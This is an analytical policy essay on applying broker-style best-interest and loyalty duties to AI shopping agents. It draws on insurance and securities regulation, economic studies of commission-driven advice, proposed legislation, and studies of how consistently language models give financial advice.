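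Under the model's safe harbour, brokers, investment advisers and retirement-plan fiduciaries who follow a comparable standard, such as Regulation Best Interest, also satisfy the model's requirements for recommending annuities. This holds even for fixed annuities, which that federal rule doesn't itself cover. NAIC's *Annuity Best Interest Regulatory Guidance and Considerations* (2025) says insurers still need a reasonable basis for believing that each annuity meets the customer's needs, and that waiting for complaints is not adequate supervision. A similar provision for buying agents would spare a provider from building separate compliance systems for securities and insurance, but customers would get only as much protection as the borrowed standard provides.

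According to the NAIC (2025), every state except New York had implemented the 2020 revisions by August 2025, but the District of Columbia had not. NAIC's *Suitability in Annuity Transactions Model Regulation* (2025), a chart of state laws, lists the District's rule under an older version of the model.

The rule has been widely adopted, but groups still disagree about whether it works. Hilton (2026), in *NAIC annuity guidance updates divide insurance and advisory groups*, reports that seven industry associations told the NAIC it is "working as intended", while the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards called it "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a new model that treats compensation as a conflict. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Michigan's insurance regulator offered something closer to evidence. It had found that many companies don't gather all the necessary information,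 and that in some cases when a customer is replacing an annuity, they learn too little to tell whether the new one is better for the customer.

### New York's stricter rule

New York set its own standard by amending its Regulation 187. *Suitability and Best Interests in Life Insurance and Annuity Transactions* (2018), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the amended regulation as a dramatic expansion of the duties of 158,000 producers (agents and brokers). The earlier version covered only annuities and required only that recommendations be suitable. According to LIMRA (2019), a life insurance research association, the new standard took effect for annuities in August 2019 and for life insurance in February 2020.

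| | Model Regulation 275 | New York's Regulation 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Annuities | Annuities and most life insurance |
| The producer's own interest | May not come ahead of the consumer's | May not influence the recommendation |
| Advice not to make a transaction | Not covered | Covered |
| Contracts the customer already owns | Covered when she exchanges or replaces an annuity | Certain other transactions covered too |

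The second row matters most for the 68-year-old. Under New York's wording, a provider could sell Policy B and collect the $35 only if the $35 played no part in the recommendation. That protects her better than the model does, but it raises the question of motive, which the SEC avoided in its own rule. A regulator would have to show what influenced the recommendation, and a human producer can nearly always give another reason.

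Producers' associations challenged the regulation in court. In April 2021 an intermediate appeals court unanimously declared it unconstitutionally vague, as JD Supra reports. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that decision in October 2022. The duty requires producers to reasonably recommend a suitable policy that will benefit the consumer, without considering their own financial gain. ThinkAdvisor's *Top State Court Revives New York Annuity Sales Standards* (2022) quotes Judge Madeline Singas, who wrote that the duty does not require producers "to identify the single best policy for a consumer".

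The federal case against Western International Securities settled before the judge ruled on a similar vagueness defence, so the New York decision is a useful precedent for anyone drafting a duty for buying agents. The decision suggests that a legislature or regulator can impose a best-interest standard without defining "best", as long as it describes the conduct it expects. But the decision binds only New York's courts, and it concerned licensed professionals, who have training and established practice to help them interpret the standard.

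### The European test

European Union law closes the gap that *Murphy* left open. Under the Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016, anyone who distributes insurance must specify the customer's "demands and needs" before the sale, using information she has given, and may propose only contracts consistent with them. This applies to nearly all insurance, even when it is sold without advice. A distributor would therefore have to find out enough about the 68-year-old to see that Policy A doesn't fit. If the distributor gives advice, it must also make a personal recommendation and explain why that product would best meet her demands and needs. The consistency test works much like suitability, since both B and C would pass it. The directive adds a general duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in accordance with the customer's best interests, which gives a regulator another ground for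 objecting to B.

### Whether duties change what people buy

Stricter wording does little for customers if producers keep selling the same products. Three economic studies are relevant, one on advice under commissions and two on the effects of changing the legal duty.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), sent trained people posing as customers to life insurance sellers in India. The visitors' circumstances called for term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings, paid the sellers much higher commissions. It was a poor buy, because a customer could get the same cover and more savings by buying a term policy and saving the difference in price in the bank. In 60% to 80% of visits, the sellers recommended the unsuitable product. Visitors who said they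 were interested in term insurance got good advice more often, but most still got bad advice.

The sellers also tended to go along with whatever a visitor already believed, even if it was wrong. When India began to require disclosure of the commission on one type of policy, they switched to recommending another type that paid well and had no such requirement. Advice improved somewhat when the visitor mentioned talking to a competing seller. These findings show how far commissions can pull advice away from a customer's needs and how easily sellers can get around a rule that covers only one product, but they don't measure the effect of a best-interest duty.

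*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares brokers' individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying income at a later date, in neighbouring counties on either side of US state borders. Common law holds brokers to a fiduciary duty in some states but not others. Registered investment advisers owe one in every state, so the study used them as a check on other differences between the states. Fiduciary duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities that brokers sold by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or roughly $250 a year on $100,000. Brokers under the duty sold fewer variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds, and the ones they did sell tended to be better.

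This is fairly strong evidence, because people just across a state line face much the same economy and choice of products. Its main limitation here is that it concerns a fiduciary duty rather than the milder standard in Model 275.

In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2020), Egan, Ge and Tang found that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse variable annuities, and that sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the Department of Labor moved to impose a fiduciary standard on retirement accounts, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made relatively more low-expense ones available. This before-and-after comparison is less convincing than one across a border, because other things changed in those years too. The rule also never took full effect, so the drop largely reflects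 what firms did in anticipation of it.

### Access to advice

The usual objection to stricter duties is that they leave some customers without advice. A producer who must ask more questions and document more answers spends more on each sale, and may stop serving people with little to invest. The Iowa Insurance Division defended the milder standard in Model 275 partly by saying it would let more middle-class Iowans keep the services they choose. In the New York case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the regulator had not adequately considered the cost of Regulation 187. The SIFMA survey that the SEC cited also supports the objection.

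The two American studies give this objection only limited support. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no clear drop in the total number of annuities sold where brokers owed a fiduciary duty. In their economic model, better advice explained more of the improvement than higher compliance costs did. Egan and colleagues estimated that investors as a whole were better off even though many variable annuity sales were lost, because the losses were concentrated among expensive products. That estimate depends on assumptions about what people would otherwise have bought. The objection concerns people who lose their adviser and buy nothing, and sales records can't show what happens to them.

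Part of the objection is weaker for buying agents. Small customers are unprofitable for a human producer because an hour of the producer's time costs the same whether the customer has $5,000 or $500,000, but having an AI agent ask five more questions costs its provider very little. Lost commission income would still be a problem if the duty made commissions harder to earn.

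## Which agents, purchases and companies the duty would cover

A broker owes a customer a best-interest duty only when recommending something. If lawmakers applied the same rule to buying agents, courts would have to decide whether an agent had recommended a product or only bought what the user asked for. Many agents do both, sometimes in the same conversation.

### What counts as a recommendation

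FINRA decides case by case whether a message counts as a recommendation, mainly by asking whether the customer would reasonably see it as a "call to action". For example, sending a customer a research report she requested may not count, but sending the same report with a note urging her to act on it could. A firm has to apply the test even when a computer program decides what to send. The most detailed guidance on software is *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001) from NASD, the brokers' association that later became part of FINRA.

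The notice gives examples on both sides of the line.

| Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A search tool that the customer directs herself, which covers a wide range of securities and ranks them by criteria she picks | A tool that takes her age, finances and risk tolerance and lists specific securities she could buy |
| A price or news alert that she signed up for | A suggestion to buy a security, based on the firm's tracking of her online activity |
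| A suggested mix of assets, such as 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash | The same mix followed by a list of securities that would achieve it (depending on the context) |

The exemption for search tools applies only if the firm does not rig the tool to favour securities that it trades in or has rated a "buy". A provider that quietly restricted its agent's search to insurers that pay commissions would therefore lose the exemption. NASAA (2001), the association of state securities regulators, welcomed the guidelines but acknowledged that they left much unclear.

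Whether the duty applies could also depend on payment. When a broker makes a recommendation to someone who isn't yet a customer, FINRA applies the suitability rule only if she then buys through the broker's firm or the firm earns something from her purchase. Under that approach, a provider would owe a duty to a buyer who followed its agent's advice and bought from another store, if that store paid the provider for sending her.

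### Orders, options and discretion

Suppose the 68-year-old tells her agent to buy Policy C and names the insurer. A broker who only takes an order like this has no duty to check whether the product suits the customer. But if she names a television that three stores sell, the agent still has to choose the store. The MSRB, which writes rules for dealers in municipal bonds, requires dealers who trade with customers on their own account to charge a fair price even when they didn't recommend the trade. A sensible rule for agents would cover only the choices the buyer left open. The agent wouldn't have to ask whether she plays video games, but it couldn't let a store's payments to its provider lead it to choose the most expensive store.

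If she asks for options instead, whether the duty applies depends on how she asks. "Show me travel policies under $150, cheapest first" makes the agent a search tool that she directs. "Which policies would suit me?" asks for a tailored answer, and an agent that uses her health records to give one is doing what the right-hand column of the table describes. A provider couldn't avoid the duty by having the agent list three policies without naming a favourite, because NASD's example of a recommendation is a list.

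An agent that chooses and pays for a product has implicitly recommended it, but a duty designed for recommendations may be too weak when the agent also makes the purchase. Courts generally treat human brokers with discretion over a customer's account as fiduciaries, and FINRA's Rule 3260 also requires the customer to authorise that discretion in writing beforehand and the firm to review the account frequently. The rule exempts a broker who decides only when to buy a specified security or at what price. An agent told to buy a particular television is in roughly the same position.

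The treatment is stricter because the customer loses her chance to say no. That reason also applies to AI agents, though with less force, because a buyer's approval was never much of a check on them. Treating the two cases very differently is also risky in practice. If only agents with discretion owed a fiduciary duty, providers could escape it by adding an "approve" button that most people would tap without reading.

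The same duty of loyalty should apply to every agent that selects a product, and the provider's other obligations should depend on how much discretion the agent has. An agent that pays without asking should have clear limits set in advance. If it also has standing authority to renew an annual insurance policy, it should look for a better one before each renewal, much as an investment adviser monitors a client's account. A one-off purchase wouldn't create that obligation.

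### Which purchases justify the cost

Lawmakers could apply one rule to every purchase or make the duty stricter when more is at stake. A single rule would be easy to understand, but it would require an agent to investigate detergent as thoroughly as insurance. A price threshold would be a poor way to scale the duty, as the purchases below show. Their prices are illustrative.

| Purchase | Price | Whether the buyer can undo it | What a bad choice could cost her |
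|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent | $12 | Usually, but it is rarely worth the trouble | A few dollars |
| Laptop | $800 | Often, within the return period | Up to $800 |
| Herbal supplement | $20 | Not once she has taken it | A dangerous interaction with her heart medicine |
| Policy A | $90 | Not once she needs to claim | The $4,000 trip, plus any medical bills |

A $500 threshold would cover the laptop but exempt the two purchases that could hurt her most. Potential harm and reversibility are better guides than price, although they are harder to write into a rule.

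The case for scaling effort to the stakes applies mainly to the duty of care, because each extra question or comparison takes some of the buyer's time and some of the provider's computing. Loyalty requires no such effort, and small breaches add up. If a provider's agent paid 50 cents too much on each of 100 million small orders in return for commissions, buyers would lose $50 million, but no single buyer would have a loss worth complaining about. This favours applying the duty of loyalty equally to all purchases and scaling only the duty of care.

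### When a provider may already need a licence

For some products, the law already restricts who may do an agent's job. US states generally require a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Under the NAIC's model licensing law, soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. An agent that only explains what travel insurance usually covers probably doesn't need a licence, but one that tells the 68-year-old to take Policy B, and earns its provider $35 when she does, looks much more like it is doing work that requires one. The model law also forbids insurers to pay commissions for this work to anyone who lacks a required licence, so a provider that expects the $35 should find out whether it needs a licence before it launches the agent.

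Securities law makes similar distinctions. A business paid to advise people about securities is generally an investment adviser, and one that carries out trades for others is generally a broker. Both usually have to register. Publishers of impersonal advice are exempt, but an agent that picks shares for one person's retirement is giving personal advice. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood now lets customers' agents trade shares independently. Robinhood's registration wouldn't necessarily cover another company whose agent decides what to buy.

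A provider that has to register as an investment adviser already owes a fiduciary duty, so a new duty would make the most difference for televisions, groceries and other goods that nobody needs a licence to recommend.

### Who would owe the duty

The duty has to fall on a company, because a buyer can't sue software, which has no legal personality and no assets.

Agency law may already place this duty on the provider, since the provider offers to act for the buyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that it does, because the buyer doesn't directly control the provider. She can tell the agent to spend no more than $150, but she can't tell the provider how to rank insurers or whose commissions to accept. However, a client doesn't control how a lawyer drafts a contract either, and the lawyer still represents her. A court could decide that a company which advertises an agent to "shop for you"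 has accepted the same role. But nobody can be confident that courts will, and buyers would have to wait years for an answer.

Providers also have some influence over their legal status. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, a report on an April 2025 Stanford workshop, sets out three models from the lawyer Diana Stern. A provider can act as a fiduciary, as a contractor with only the duties in its contract, or as a technology provider that supplies a tool and leaves the risk with the user, as some current terms of service do. A provider that earns commissions has an incentive to call itself a technology provider.

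Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose the duty on developers as well as providers. Providers are the better place to start, because they sign the deals with sellers and decide where the agent may search. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model may not know that a customer uses it to sell insurance. But if a developer trained its model to favour certain sellers, every provider using that model could unknowingly pass on the bias, and a duty that covered only providers would miss the company responsible.

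### The Stanford proposal

The Stanford brief, published in August 2026, proposes four obligations for the companies behind an agent:

1. Disclose any material commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
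4. Get her consent before high-stakes actions, or before any action in sensitive areas defined by statute, such as financial services.

These obligations would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the task the user delegated. This limit is modeled on the 1974 federal law on employee benefit plans, which makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Under the brief's proposal, the duty would start in sectors that already have regulators, such as health care and finance. According to the brief, private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce the duty, because buyers can't see when an agent steers their purchases and usually lose little when it does.

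The limits make the proposal easier to defend, but they leave gaps. All four obligations concern loyalty or consent, so an agent that checked two insurers, never found Policy C and bought Policy B would breach none of them as long as the provider disclosed the $35 and the buyer consented. An agent that only suggests products might also fall outside the proposal, since it arguably exercises no delegated authority. A broker who did the same would owe a duty.

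### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, would create a broader duty. The June draft would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers, on the same terms as if they used the platform themselves. In return, the agent could not benefit at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person" in similar circumstances. The care required would therefore depend on the purchase, without a price threshold, since a prudent person spends longer choosing insurance than detergent. Users could not waive any of these duties. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for violations.

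Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists no other sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there later that month.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, promises that agents will have to act "in the best interests of users". The June draft's list of duties doesn't use that phrase. It forbids conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but the $35 on Policy B goes to the provider. A court would probably read the clause to include the provider, though a careful drafter would name the provider explicitly. The draft also attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern or practice.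 That suits a regulator looking for steering, which may be visible only across thousands of sales, but it does little for one woman with the wrong policy.

Coverage is a bigger problem because the draft defines these agents by their authority to deal with large platforms. An agent that bought only from small insurers' websites might not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a browser and act as the user. Most agent orders in Forter's network now go through ordinary store pages, so the bill could leave them out unless its sponsors rewrite it or providers move to the interfaces it requires.

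The choice of regulator is also open to question. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that the Supreme Court this year upheld the president's power to fire members of independent commissions. She thinks the bill may assume the Federal Trade Commission is more independent than it now is, especially in deciding who may register.

### The European approach

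EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they are taking on an obligation to pay, and CERRE says it is unresolved whether an agent can do this for them. Busch's paper therefore recommends that lawmakers first settle whether contracts made through agents are valid. It also recommends building disclosure, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use to buy things, so that compliance would be largely automatic.

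Busch wants rules proportionate to risk, but he distinguishes between agents rather than purchases. He separates agents that need confirmation at every step from those that act alone, and agents run by a marketplace from independent ones, which raise different concerns. These distinctions complement a scale based on harm, because a marketplace has a reason to make its agent favour the marketplace's own goods whether the purchase is detergent or a laptop.

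According to the paper, the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is an opportunity to make these changes. Early rules might misjudge a new technology, but the paper argues that delay is the greater risk because the EU's last round of platform laws came after the market had consolidated.

### Objections to the duty

Some people will see the duty as paternalistic. A buyer may want the cheapest insurance policy despite the risk, or a handbag mainly for its logo. A well-drafted duty can respect this by judging the agent against the buyer's wishes rather than the regulator's. The objection is stronger against rules that buyers can't waive. Under Warner's draft, an agent could never use a buyer's data for advertising, even if she understood this and preferred it to paying a subscription. The Stanford proposal would let her agree to it.

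Small providers have a different complaint, which is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A programme costing $500,000 a year would come to 50 cents a user for a provider with a million users and $50 for one with 10,000. Warner's draft reduces this burden by letting providers register through self-attestation. But it also counts a person who runs an agent solely for herself as a provider, so a hobbyist would have to register before her own software could use a platform's new interface. Exempting small companies from the duty would be a mistake, because a bad insurance policy does just as much harm when a small company's agent buys it. It would be reasonable, though, to reduce their paperwork and to exempt people who run agents only for themselves.

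The objection that the duty is too vague is harder to answer. Goodman observes that shoppers weigh price and quality against status and ethics, often inconsistently, and that an agent may have to infer the balance. If the agent picks the more expensive product from a seller that pays its provider, a mistake about the shopper's tastes may look the same as favouritism. Goodman also doubts that current tools can produce a reliable record of why an agent acted as it did. Owens and Law respond to arguments of this kind that if companies can't tell whether their agents are loyal, that is a reason not to release them, rather than a reason not to regulate them.

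That reply goes too far because it would also rule out agents that involve no commissions. Securities law suggests a more moderate answer. The SEC doesn't have to prove why a broker made a recommendation, and New York's highest court upheld a best-interest rule that didn't define "best". A regulator could ask whether the provider disclosed and controlled the payment, and whether the agent made a reasonable inquiry into what the buyer wanted. Policy B would not be difficult to judge by that test, though some other cases would be.

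### Whether competition would do the job

One objection is that the market will produce loyal agents without a new law. Consumer Reports suggests that a provider willing to act as a fiduciary could attract users who want an agent they can trust. The advisory firm that challenged Regulation Best Interest provides some precedent, since it had won clients by advertising its fiduciary duty.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, built a mathematical model of a related kind of competition. Each user has an agent that collects recommendations from several platforms and picks one. The platforms can't change their products, but they can exaggerate. If a product's true value to the user is *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform reports

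*r* + *λ*(1 − *r*),

where *λ* is the degree of exaggeration. With a true value of 0.6 and *λ* of 0.5, it reports 0.8. The agent learns the true value only of what the user actually consumes. It can then keep a record of how much each platform has exaggerated to her and discount that platform's later claims.

Without those records, the model has an equilibrium in which every platform reports 1. The reports then carry no information, so the agent in effect chooses at random. In simulations where the platforms learned which reports benefited them, the average user did worse than if she had stayed with her original platform, whether there were 2 platforms or 32.

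Keeping records improved the results, but the average user was worse off after the first 64 rounds than on their original platform. A household that shops online every week would make 64 purchases in little more than a year, while someone who buys travel insurance twice a year would take 32 years. After 4,096 rounds the average user was better off by 0.048 on the same scale, though about a third of users were still worse off. In a second simulation, based on Amazon product data, competition brought no clear gain over staying on the original platform.

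The model can't show whether competition makes agents loyal, because its agents are loyal from the start and the competition is between the platforms that sell to them. It does show how much depends on what buyers learn after a purchase. Users in the simulation discover exactly what each product was worth to them, but real buyers learn less. A woman whose agent buys Policy B, for example, gets the cover she needs and never finds out that Policy C existed, so she has no reason to switch providers.

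Outside testing could supply some of the missing feedback. In the model, users need more purchases as the number of platforms grows because each user learns alone. A consumer group could send the same request to an agent a thousand times, with and without a commission at stake, and publish the results. Consumer Reports is exploring prototype tests of loyalty. Such tests would help buyers compare providers, and a regulator could enforce a legal duty against a provider that advertised its loyalty but failed the tests.

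## What the agent must know about the buyer

A duty of care starts with facts about the customer, and the rules for brokers list them. Under FINRA Rule 2111, a customer's profile includes her age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon she may need the money back) and risk tolerance, plus anything else she discloses in connection with the recommendation. *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*, published in eCFR, the online federal rulebook, uses the same list.

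Most of these facts have a counterpart in ordinary shopping. For a laptop, the profile might look like this.

| What a broker must learn | Counterpart for a purchase | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investment objectives | What she will use it for | Editing video, not just email |
| Time horizon | When she needs it and how long it must last | By Monday, for four years |
| Financial situation, liquidity needs | Budget and means of payment | Up to $800, no instalments |
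| Other investments | What she already owns | A monitor with an older type of plug |
| Investment experience | How well she knows such products | Can't add memory herself |
| Risk tolerance | How much chance of a dud she accepts | Nothing refurbished |
| Age | Physical needs and constraints | Poor eyesight, so a large screen |

Tax status rarely matters outside business purchases. Health and safety matter far more than you would expect from the brokers' list, because ordinary products, unlike shares, can set off an allergy or interact with heart medicine. Any profile for ordinary purchases should include health and safety explicitly.

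Few purchases require the buyer's whole profile. A broker may leave out a fact if he has good grounds to think it irrelevant and documents those grounds specifically. FINRA lets a firm do this once for a whole category of customers or accounts. A provider could similarly record that an agent buying detergent needs to know about the buyer's skin allergies and type of washing machine, but not income.

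A profile also applies only to a particular purpose. A customer with several accounts may have a different profile for each, and according to FINRA, the firm can't use facts from one account to justify a recommendation that would be wrong for another. Agents that remember past purchases need a similar rule. If a woman buys running shoes for herself and later wants a pair for her grandson, the agent shouldn't choose his based on her size and preferences.

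### Missing and contradictory answers

Under FINRA's guidance, a broker can usually meet the standard of reasonable diligence by asking the customer for information directly. He may rely on the answers unless the questions were confusing, the customer shows signs of mental decline, or something else suggests the information is wrong. He doesn't have to ask whether there is anything else he should know, though FINRA thinks it better to learn as much relevant information as possible.

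If the customer refuses to answer, the broker may not assume the facts she withholds. He can still recommend something if he knows enough without them. If he doesn't, the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations advises that he generally decline to make a recommendation until he has the information. When her objectives conflict, he should find out what she means. He should update her profile when he has reason to think her circumstances have changed, for example after a marriage, a birth or retirement.

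The question of how software could do this arose with robo-advisers, online services that choose and manage an investment portfolio by algorithm, usually after the client fills in a questionnaire. They typically register as investment advisers, so they owe clients a fiduciary duty, as the SEC reminded them. FINRA published a review of digital advice tools in March 2016, and SEC staff issued guidance in February 2017, but neither document created new legal requirements. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of materials, reprints both.

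Client-facing tools asked four to twelve questions. Some firms averaged contradictory answers, which FINRA called a poor practice because it could put a customer in a portfolio riskier than she could tolerate. Using the more cautious answer was better, but she could still end up with a portfolio she didn't want. FINRA preferred that firms point out the contradiction and ask more questions. The same applies to a shopper who wants a laptop that is both powerful and very cheap. An agent that averages the two requests buys her a mediocre laptop at a middling price, which she didn't ask for.

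SEC staff found that some robo-advisers built a portfolio from only a client's age, income and financial goals. Some questionnaires left no room to explain an answer, and some services weren't set up for employees to ask follow-up questions. The SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers alert clients when their answers seemed inconsistent, and warned the firms not to imply that they considered information beyond the questionnaire if they didn't. An agent that has access to a buyer's email but relies only on her one-sentence request could similarly mislead her into thinking it had considered her email.

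Two of FINRA's other suggestions would work well for buying agents. FINRA suggests that a firm find out whether a customer should be investing at all, since she might do better to pay off debt, and that it ask questions to identify when she needs a human adviser. Similarly, a buying agent should be able to conclude that the buyer already owns something that will do, or that she should ask a pharmacist.

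The designers of those questionnaires had to think of every question in advance, but an agent built on a language model can ask follow-up questions. Many of the agents in Visa's shopping test still failed to ask obvious questions.

### When one answer decides the advice

A full profile is of little use if most of it doesn't affect the recommendation. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested this by asking four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano) to divide each of 1,000 synthetic clients' money among 20 investment products. The clients' ages, incomes, savings, debts and other traits varied almost independently, to separate the effect of each.

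To find out which facts drove the advice, they fitted a surrogate, a simpler statistical model that predicts the AI model's allocation from the client's profile. A surrogate shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction. If *s*₁ is the first fact's share of the total importance, *s*₂ the second's and so on, the concentration score is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

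If four facts are equally important, each has a share of 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, the lowest possible. If one fact has a share of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, the score is 0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025 = 0.73. If only one fact matters, the score is 1.

GPT-4o scored 0.78 for the share of money it put into equities (company shares), and the surrogate explained about 88% of the variation in that share. Across most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income contributed very little. GPT-5.4 used more of the profile. Risk tolerance accounted for 55% of the weight in its equity recommendations, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. The figure for Mini was 54%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on using the largest model.

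A high score isn't always a fault. Whether the client was saving for education had the strongest influence on GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, with 84% of the weight. That seems sensible, since the products on offer included a college savings plan. Risk tolerance is a harder case. Ross and Lo acknowledge that other researchers consider a strong response to it broadly appropriate. But they object that it measures only a client's willingness to take risks, while suitability requires an adviser to assess her capacity to absorb losses too. A 70-year-old with small savings may tick "aggressive" and still be unable to absorb the losses from a market crash.

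Web search, which buying agents rely on, helped only partly. When Ross and Lo required the models to search, concentration fell for several kinds of investment, but the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios also became more alike across clients.

The study covered only investments, used invented clients, and tested one developer's models, which newer ones have since replaced. But a shopping agent could easily make the same kind of mistake by giving nearly all the weight to a buyer's stated price limit and little to what she needs the product for.

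### The same person, asked twice

Relying heavily on one answer is riskier when people answer inconsistently. A US survey asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 which of four statements best described how much financial risk they would take, and 41% chose a different statement the second time.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used this survey to test seven models from five developers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They described each of 800 real households to each model twice. The two descriptions gave the same age, education, income and wealth, and differed only in whether they used the household's 2007 or 2009 answer. Each time, the model recommended a percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

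| What differed between the two requests | Average change in the recommended stock share |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt twice, 200 households) | 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points |
| The 2007 or 2009 risk answer, all 800 households | 10 to 16 points |
| The same, only households whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

The ranges cover the seven models. For a household with $100,000, a change of 30 percentage points moves $30,000 into or out of the stock market. The first row shows that random variation in the models' output explains little of the change.

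Some movement is reasonable, because the answer does carry information about the client. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

*λ* = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

Here *ρ* is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between the two years' answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that other facts about the household predict. With *ρ* = 0.47 and *R*² = 0.21, *λ* is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33. An adviser should therefore start from the answer the other facts predict and move about a third of the way toward the client's actual answer. If a client's circumstances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and she picks level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33.

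By this standard the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. That figure is less certain than the swing itself, because it assumes that each model applies its true view of how attitude should affect advice when told that the answer is very reliable, which nobody can verify. The financial crisis also gave some people good reason to change their minds between 2007 and 2009, so the answer may be more reliable than those changes suggest. If its reliability were as high as 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly in line with the standard, but the other six models would still move their advice 30% to 50% too far. The swing was no smaller in a separate test with 171 people who had rated their risk tolerance twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

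Telling the models that the adviser was a fiduciary who must act in the client's best interest made little difference. When the researchers added this instruction for the first 100 households, the average swing changed by between −1.0 and +1.6 points, depending on the model. The test measured consistency, not loyalty, so the instruction might do more to counter the influence of a commission. But a provider shouldn't expect to meet the duty of care by adding the words "best interest" to a prompt.

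Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable worked better, reducing the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models. But it also raised the average stock allocation recommended to clients who had said they would take no financial risk, from 4% to 22%. This corrected the advice for any who had answered carelessly, but went against the wishes of those who meant what they said. Adding three questions about investing made the advice steadier for most models, but also made it more alike across clients, by about as much.

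The most effective remedy was for the models to ask the client about a changed answer before advising. In a further test, 200 households gave an answer one level away from their previous one. When the models advised at once, the change moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When they asked first and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation moved by only 1.9 points. When she confirmed that she had changed her mind, the models followed her new answer slightly more strongly than when they hadn't asked. The warning about unreliable answers, by contrast, cut the response to a genuine change roughly in half.

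These results are a best case because Bakshi and colleagues supplied the question and scripted unambiguous replies from the client. A real agent must notice that it needs to ask, and real buyers give vague answers. The 28,000 replies in the test cost about $60, or a fifth of a cent each, so the main burden of a question is the time the buyer spends answering it.

### When the agent should ask

If an agent asks 12 questions before ordering detergent, the buyer would be quicker buying it herself. An agent should ask a question when the answer could change its choice and the expected loss from guessing wrong outweighs the buyer's time and effort in answering.

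Suppose an agent is buying a laptop, and there is a 10% chance that its first choice won't run a program the buyer needs. If returning the laptop would cost her $60 in postage and time, the expected loss is $6. A question that takes her 15 seconds costs about 8 cents if her time is worth $20 an hour, so the agent should ask. For detergent, a 2% chance of a scent she dislikes, at a cost of $3, is an expected loss of 6 cents, so the agent can reasonably guess. But a 1% chance of a rash that would cost her $50 is an expected loss of 50 cents, which justifies asking about allergies once and remembering the answer.

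These probabilities are invented, and an agent's own estimates will often be rough. Precision matters little when the two sides differ by a factor of 75, as they do for the laptop. If a purchase could injure someone, the agent should ask even if it thinks the chance is very small, because its estimate is least reliable when it knows nothing about the buyer's health.

The agent should also ask when a request contradicts itself or what the agent already knows about the buyer. If a buyer who has always ordered decaffeinated coffee asks for ordinary coffee, she may have changed her mind, be expecting guests, or have made a mistake. Without asking, the agent could act on a mistake by following the request, or override a deliberate choice by following her order history.

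Asking questions also makes the service fairer to people who write short or unpractised requests. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 US adults to write prompts for financial advice and submitted the prompts to GPT-5.2. The model recommended lower stock holdings in response to prompts from women and from people with less financial knowledge. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in their recommended holdings of diversified stock funds. An agent that asked every buyer the same few essential questions would depend less on what each buyer thought to mention. But the provider would have to choose those questions to benefit the buyer, not to steer her towards a sponsor's product.

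### Inference and privacy

An agent can also learn facts about a buyer without asking. For example, it could learn about a heart condition from a pharmacy receipt. Human brokers have much less information to search, which is partly why the rules for them focus on what they must ask.

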